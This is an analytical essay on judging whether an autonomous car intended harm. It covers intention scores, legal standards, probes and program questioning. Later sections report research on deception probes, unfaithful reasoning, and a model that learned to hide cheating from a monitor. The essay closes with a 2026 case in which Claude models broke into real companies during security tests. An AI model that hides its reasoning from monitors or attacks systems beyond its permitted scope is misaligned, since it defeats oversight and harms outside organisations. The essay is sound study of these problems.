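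Under the Code, killing someone purposely or knowingly is murder. Killing recklessly is normally manslaughter, though it can be murder if it shows extreme indifference to human life. Killing negligently is a lesser crime. So three cars with the same policy could correspond to three different offences, though the mistaken avoider might correspond to no offence.

The first three mental states concern what the person actually had in mind. For negligence, the Code replaces this with what he should have been aware of, much as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner replace the lazy doctor's probabilities. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved, so a small misjudgement is not enough.

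The mistaken avoider knowingly takes a risk, since it puts the chance of a collision at 0.1 if it swerves. But it puts the chance at 0.6 if it brakes, so the risk it takes is justified by its own beliefs, and it would not be reckless. The mistaken harmer, which brakes and usually misses, corresponds to someone guilty of an attempt, because guilt for an attempt under the Code depends largely on what the person believed he was doing.

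A mistake of fact is a defence under the Code if it means the person lacked the mental state the crime requires. If the hunter honestly took his companion for a deer, he didn't knowingly kill a person, so the mistake clears him of murder. It doesn't clear him of negligent homicide if a reasonable hunter would have looked more carefully.

The outcome also matters in law. Cushman describes two drunk drivers in Massachusetts who both lose control on an icy road. One hits a tree and can expect a fine of $250. The other kills a girl and faces between two and a half and 15 years in prison. Both took the same risk, and they may have had the same beliefs about it.

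### Blaming the car or its makers

An analyst can calculate a degree of blameworthiness for anything to which she can assign probabilities, a utility function and a choice of actions, but that doesn't mean blaming it makes sense. Many philosophers think that only an agent who can understand moral reasons and respond to them can deserve blame, and a car that estimates collision risks may lack this ability. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner want artificial agents to be able to evaluate moral responsibility when choosing what to do. A car could use the figure of 0.7 as a reason not to swerve even if nobody would be entitled to blame the car.

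If only the makers can be to blame, the investigator has to assess what they did, such as releasing the car without testing it on walking pedestrians. Blame then depends on what the engineers believed, or should have believed, when they made that decision. Their e-mails and test reports may show this more clearly than anything in the car.

But groups of makers raise a further problem, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate with fishermen who together destroy a fish stock. If each fisherman is confident that the others will overfish, he thinks his own catch makes almost no difference, so his degree of blameworthiness is low. The group has a degree close to 1 when judged as a single agent. The same could happen if ten managers all vote to release a car and only six votes are needed. A manager who was sure that the other nine would vote in favour has a degree of 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner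 suggest dividing the group's blame using Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which is 1/5 for each manager because four others would have to change their votes before his own vote was decisive.

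## What evidence of intentional behaviour can establish

An investigator who has only a car's policy and a model of its environment can be wrong about the car's intentions in two ways. First, what she observed may be a coincidence, or her figures may be imprecise. More data will reduce both problems. Second, the car may have had a different combination of belief and goal that leads to the same actions, in which case more data of the same kind won't help. Cano Córdoba and colleagues don't separate these two sources of error when they call their evidence incomplete.

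### Two kinds of incompleteness

Suppose someone wrote a car's policy by tossing a coin to choose between two actions in each state, which would make it a random agent of the kind Cano Córdoba mentions. The chance that the policy would pick the more dangerous action in all of ten states is 1 in 1,024. An agent that knew the risks and aimed to cause harm would pick that action every time, and so would an agent that aimed to avoid harm but had the risks the wrong way round.

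Suppose the investigator initially thinks the coin-toss policy as likely as an informed harmer, and a mistaken avoider four times as likely:

| States examined, all with the more dangerous action | Informed harmer against coin-toss policy | Informed harmer against mistaken avoider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 1 to 4 |

The random agent is the easy case. The last column stays the same as long as the avoider's mistake covers all ten states. If the avoider is wrong only about walking pedestrians, the investigator can expose the mistake by watching what it does near standing ones, but that requires a new kind of observation. Bellot and colleagues prove something similar for an AI system's choices in an unfamiliar environment. An observer can put tighter bounds on what the system will prefer there if she knows that its beliefs are correct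 in several environments instead of one.

Imprecision also shrinks with more data. If the investigator estimates a collision probability of 0.9 by running a simulator, her standard error is about 0.03 after 100 runs and 0.003 after 10,000. In the traffic study, the standard deviation of the intention quotient between repeated analyses fell from 0.03 with six traces to 0.01 with 21. The result became more repeatable, which has no bearing on what the car believed. More runs won't correct an inaccurate simulator. If the simulated tyres grip less well than real ones, she needs measurements from a real road.

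### From a quotient to a probability

Take the single decision again, where the true risk of a collision is 0.9 for swerving and 0.2 for braking. Every car that swerves has a quotient of 1. To find out how likely it is that such a car meant to hit the pedestrian, the investigator needs to know how common each kind of car is. The starting figures here are again illustrative:

| Car | Before the swerve | After the swerve | After it swerves again with corrected beliefs | After it also declines an equally quick, safe route |
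|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed harmer | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| Mistaken avoider | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Informed hurrier | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.9375 | 0 |
| Informed avoider | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three kinds of car that would swerve had a combined probability of 0.20, so after the swerve the probability that the car is a harmer, and therefore intended a collision, is 0.01/0.20, or 5%. Yet the quotient has its highest possible value. If hurriers had made up 75% of cars and informed avoiders only 20%, the probability would have been 0.01/0.80, or 1.25%, with the same quotient. The quotient therefore can't be the probability of intention.

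Cano Córdoba's name for it, the amount of evidence, is also not quite accurate. Statisticians usually measure the strength of evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. An informed harmer is certain to swerve. Among the other cars, the proportion that swerve is 0.19/0.99, or about 0.19, so the likelihood ratio is about 5.2. If the only other cars were mistaken avoiders, all of them would swerve too, so the ratio would be 1 and the swerve would be no evidence of intention.

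### Testing the car further

The investigator learns more by changing the test than by repeating it. Suppose engineers correct the car's beliefs about the two risks and it still swerves. This rules out the mistaken avoider, but the harmer's probability rises only to 0.05/0.80 = 0.0625, because most of the probability was on hurriers.

She then adds a third route that is safe and as quick as swerving. If the hurrier gives the pedestrian any weight, it will take this route, so a car that declines it must be the harmer. But a hurrier that cares only about time has no reason to prefer either route. If such a hurrier chose by tossing a coin, one refusal would raise the probability that the car is the harmer only to about 0.12, and it would take ten refusals to raise it to about 0.99. If the safe route were slightly quicker, a single refusal would be enough to identify the harmer.

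The 1 in the last column also depends on the correction having worked. Suppose it had a one in ten chance of failing with a mistaken avoider, and that the avoider would then think the new route dangerous too. The investigator would be left with 0.05 for the harmer and 0.02 for the avoider. Scaled to add up to 1, these give the harmer a probability of about 0.71.

Correcting a belief shows what the car does when it knows the risks, but not what it believed at the time of the accident. A hurrier never cared about the collision, so it would keep swerving after the correction even if it had previously thought swerving was safe. To show that it knew of the danger when it hit the pedestrian, the investigator would need evidence from that time.

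The car may also behave differently because someone is testing it. Cano Córdoba points out that researchers have designed learning agents that hide their goals, which could mislead an observer who infers rewards from behaviour. Similarly, a car that intended harm would look innocent if it recognised the test and took the safe route.

### What the traffic study varied

Cano Córdoba and colleagues varied five features in the traffic study. Three describe the road, and one describes how cautious the pedestrian is. Only the fifth, the parked truck, changes what the car can see.

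Varying the road mainly changes the scope of agency. It provides evidence about belief only if the change makes a false belief true. Suppose an avoider hit the pedestrian because it mistook a slippery road for a dry one and braked too late. If the road were dry, it would stop in time and have a low quotient, whereas a harmer's quotient would stay high. Similarly, varying the pedestrian's caution could expose a car that expects everyone to wait for it.

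Removing the truck is a more direct test. If the car hit the pedestrian because it hadn't seen them, its quotient should fall once its view is clear. But Cano Córdoba and colleagues drew all five features at random and averaged the scores over every trace, which hides this comparison. An average quotient of 0.84 could come from 0.84 both with and without the truck, or from 0.98 with it and 0.70 without it. The second result would suggest that the car's view made a difference, so an investigator interested in belief should score the two groups separately.

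Cano Córdoba and colleagues point out that even one counterfactual trace can separate policies that look almost identical on the original trace. This is useful when the policies differ. But a car built to hit pedestrians may have the same policy as a car built to avoid them that believes every risk is the reverse of what it is, and in that case no counterfactual trace can tell the two apart.

The verdict on the careless car, "not enough evidence", is misleading. The car's quotient had settled between the thresholds, so the investigator had plenty of evidence about how it drove. The investigator had no category for a car that disregards pedestrians.

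An agent's beliefs also affect how we should read a single trace. Cano Córdoba illustrates his scores with an agent that acts towards an outcome in nearly every state and turns away from it in the last one, which he considers "too little and too late to exonerate the agent". That seems right if the agent knew what it was doing throughout, but a car that realised its mistake at the last moment and braked would produce the same pattern. An agent that intended harm would have no reason to brake then, so the late change may be the best sign in the trace that the car meant no harm.

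### When the quotient is low

A low quotient doesn't prove innocence. The mistaken harmer has a quotient of 0, even though it brakes in order to hit the pedestrian.

To see how much a low quotient shows, suppose that 1% of cars are mistaken harmers and 79%, instead of 80%, are informed avoiders. The probability that a car wants a collision is 0.02 before it acts, rises to 0.05 if it swerves, and falls to 0.01/0.80 = 0.0125 if it brakes. Braking is therefore some evidence that the car doesn't want a collision, but it reduces the already small probability that it does by less than half.

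In practice, agents that try to cause harm but fail because of mistaken beliefs are probably rarer than this, because their builders would notice that they kept missing. The 2023 paper concludes that the safe car showed "clear evidence" of acting without the intention to hit the pedestrian. This is reasonable because the car's designers had built it to drive safely. Its quotient of 0.14 wouldn't have been enough to support the same conclusion about an unknown car.

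### Which words fit the evidence

Cano Córdoba and colleagues describe their results in several ways. In the introduction, they ask whether an agent acted in a way "consistent with the intention to harm". In the traffic study, they refer to evidence that a car hit the pedestrian intentionally, and in the discussion they call it "incomplete evidence".

These phrases make different claims:

| What the investigator says about a car that swerved | What would have to be true | Does the swerve justify it? |
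|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour was consistent with an intention to hit the pedestrian | Some car with that intention would have swerved | Yes |
| Its behaviour was evidence of that intention | A car with the intention was more likely to swerve than a car without it | Yes, if some cars without the intention would have braked |
| It hit the pedestrian intentionally | The other explanations are unlikely enough to dismiss | No |

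"Consistent with" is safe but uninformative. The swerve was also consistent with an intention to miss the pedestrian, so a report that mentioned only the first possibility would mislead its readers. "Evidence of" is accurate for the illustrative cars, since the swerve raised the probability of intention from 0.01 to 0.05. The word "incomplete", which is missing from the thesis, is worth keeping because many readers will take evidence of intention to mean that the car probably had it. Naming the remaining explanations would be better still.

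Some researchers write that a system acts "as if" it had a goal, to avoid claiming that it has one. Ward and colleagues object that it isn't clear exactly what this means. Their behavioural definition is more precise because it specifies how the system would respond to certain changes. An investigator can be similarly precise by reporting that a self-driving car swerved when braking was safer, and did so again after engineers corrected its beliefs. Readers can check both statements without first agreeing on what intention is.

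### What standards of proof demand

In many civil cases, a claimant must show that a claim is more likely true than not. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. They generally decline to express this standard as a probability, but 0.9 would be a low estimate of it. After the swerve, the probability that the car intended a collision is 0.05, which meets neither standard. The probability after the car swerves with corrected beliefs also meets neither.

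The evidence supports some other claims more strongly. The harmer and the hurrier both knew that swerving was the more dangerous action, and their combined probability after the swerve is 0.05 + 0.75 = 0.80. With these figures, the investigator could say that the car probably knew of the danger even though it probably didn't want a collision. This may be what matters if the legal test is recklessness or knowledge.

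But a court might refuse to rely on the 0.80, because it comes mostly from how common hurriers are among cars. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. If the organisers sue one spectator picked at random, the probability that he didn't pay is 0.501. Yet it seems wrong to find against him when nothing connects him in particular with the offence. A court would want evidence about this particular car, such as a record showing that it had computed a high risk for swerving.

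Meeting a stricter standard of proof therefore requires finding out what the car believed, as well as raising the threshold. Cano Córdoba suggests adapting the thresholds to the standard of proof, but an investigator who raised the upper one from 0.75 to 0.99 would still classify the mistaken avoider as intentional, because its quotient is 1. The change would filter out some cars with erratic or careless policies, but none whose mistake was systematic.

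### Sensor records

The car's sensor records are the most accessible evidence. An investigator can use them to replace the MDP with a *partially observable* MDP, which also gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. She can then compare the car's policy with policies that use only the information the car had.

This can change the scores dramatically. In the four-state example, the risk when the pedestrian is walking is 0.2 for braking and 0.8 for swerving. When the pedestrian is standing, it is 0.7 for braking and 0.1 for swerving. Suppose a truck hides the pedestrian and the two states are equally likely:

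| Policies in the comparison | Lowest risk | Highest risk | Scope of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any policy, including ones that can tell the states apart | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Only policies that act the same way in both states | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

A car that can't tell whether the pedestrian is walking has the same chance of hitting them whatever it does, so on this calculation its swerve is not evidence of intention.

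The method of Cano Córdoba and colleagues lets an investigator exclude unsuitable policies, but it wouldn't give her the second row by itself. They calculate the scores separately for each state, and in *walking*, always braking still has a risk of 0.2 and always swerving a risk of 0.8. She has to average over the states that the car couldn't tell apart before she compares the policies.

She also has to decide how likely each of those states was. The car may have estimated those likelihoods differently, so its sensor records show what it could have known but not what it concluded. The records can sometimes rule out an intention, because a car that had no reading of the pedestrian couldn't have known they were there and so can't have aimed at them.

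### Questioning the program

If the investigator has the car's software, she can separate its perception from its decisions. Samuel Judson and colleagues propose a way to do this in *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023). They examine the decision program like a witness, using factual and counterfactual questions about its behaviour to try to distinguish accidents and honest design failures from malicious designs.

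The investigator only needs to understand what the program's inputs and outputs mean. She describes a situation and a behaviour, for instance "everything as in the accident, except that the classifier reports a walking pedestrian" and "the car brakes". An SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, then looks for a case that fits. If it finds one, it returns the complete case, which she can use to frame her next question. This is why Judson and colleagues compare the process to cross-examination and contrast it with a questionnaire.

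Three cars that swerve at walking pedestrians and brake for standing ones show what she could learn:

| Car | What its classifier reports for a walking pedestrian | If the program receives "walking" | If the program receives "standing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoider that confuses walking and standing | standing | brakes | swerves |
| Avoider with its rows exchanged | walking | swerves | brakes |
| Informed harmer | walking | swerves | brakes |

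The three cars have the same policy because a policy in the MDP maps the actual state to an action, leaving out what the classifier reports. The investigator can distinguish the first car by asking what its program would do with a correct report. It would drive carefully, which shows that its perception is at fault. The other two programs would respond to correct reports in the same way as each other. To distinguish them, she would need access to the risks that each program calculates. If the programs took those risks as an input, she could set them to their true values and see whether each car still swerved.

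In 2024, Judson and colleagues presented soid, a tool for this kind of questioning. The approach works best with decision programs that a solver can translate fully into logic. Large neural networks are much harder to analyse this way, and a car that uses one network for everything from camera image to steering command may have no separate classifier report to change.

### Looking inside the system

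Bellot and colleagues see the limits of behavioural evidence as a reason to study the world models that AI systems learn. One way is to train a probe, a simple classifier, on a network's internal activity. An investigator could show the car many scenes and train a probe to predict from its internal activity whether the car expects a collision.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect deception in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. They still considered this insufficient for a robust defence, and noted that a probe might be responding to something that merely accompanies deception.

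The same worry applies to belief. If researchers train a probe on scenes where a pedestrian really is walking or standing, it may learn to detect the pedestrian's movement from information that the car's network contains but never uses. The probe would then output "walking" even when the car acted on the assumption that the pedestrian was standing still. To show that a representation works as a belief, researchers have to change it and check whether the car's actions change accordingly.

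Even a very good probe of the car's beliefs would leave its goal uncertain. Suppose that after the swerve, a probe indicates that the car knew the true risks, a result it gives correctly for 99% of informed cars and wrongly for 5% of mistaken avoiders. The probability that the car is a mistaken avoider falls from 0.20 to about 0.01, but the probability that it is a harmer rises only from 0.05 to about 0.06. The hurrier and the harmer have the same beliefs, so telling them apart also requires evidence about the car's goal.

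### What the system writes down

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they act, and an investigator can read it. The reasoning may reveal both a belief and a goal, for instance if a system that controls a car writes that swerving is the safest way past the pedestrian. But it may leave out what led to the action.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models mention what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, and looked at cases where the hint had evidently changed a model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the figures may not hold for later ones.

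Written reasoning can still be much more informative than actions alone. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied a model that cheated on programming tasks (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). A second model caught far more of the cheating when it could read the first model's reasoning. But when they trained the first model to avoid suspicious-looking reasoning, it eventually learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

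A model writing that it plans to do harm is strong evidence that it has such a plan, because it had little other reason to write this. Writing nothing incriminating, or giving an innocent explanation, is weaker evidence of innocence. An investigator should therefore check whether the model's developers trained it based on how its reasoning looks.

### A case from 2026

In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional network. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), the models were told that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. Kumari's *Anthropic says its AI models breached three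 companies during security tests* reports that Anthropic found the incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed.

An observer who knew only the Claude models' actions and the true state of the network would have seen them break into real companies. Under a score calculated from the true environment, the break-ins could well have counted as evidence that the models intended to break into real companies. Anthropic explained that in most cases the models held "a false belief about whether the environment was real" (Financial Express, *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*). Anthropic found no sign that any of them was pursuing a goal of its own.

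One internal research model stopped once it recognised that it had reached a real system. This resembles a mistaken avoider that brakes as soon as someone corrects its beliefs. The stop is better evidence of what the model was trying to do than anything it had done before.

Claude Opus 4.7 is harder to classify. Help Net Security reports that this was the only case in which a model continued its attack after concluding that the environment was probably real. But in two of the four runs, it decided that the real company was deliberately part of the test. It correctly identified the target as real but thought, wrongly, that it was allowed to attack it. An investigator who asked only whether the model had mistaken a real target for a simulated one would have missed its belief that the attack was allowed, which matters more for judging what it intended.

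The evidence for these beliefs varies in strength. The instructions gave every model a reason to think it was in a simulation, and anyone can confirm this without relying on what the models wrote. The instructions explain less about the two runs where Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that the target looked genuine. The claim that it still thought the company was part of the exercise depends mainly on its own reasoning, as Kumari describes it, and on Anthropic's reading of that reasoning. Outside investigators could test the claim by rerunning the exercise with an explicit statement that the company was real and off limits. If the model then stopped, its stated belief would be much more credible.
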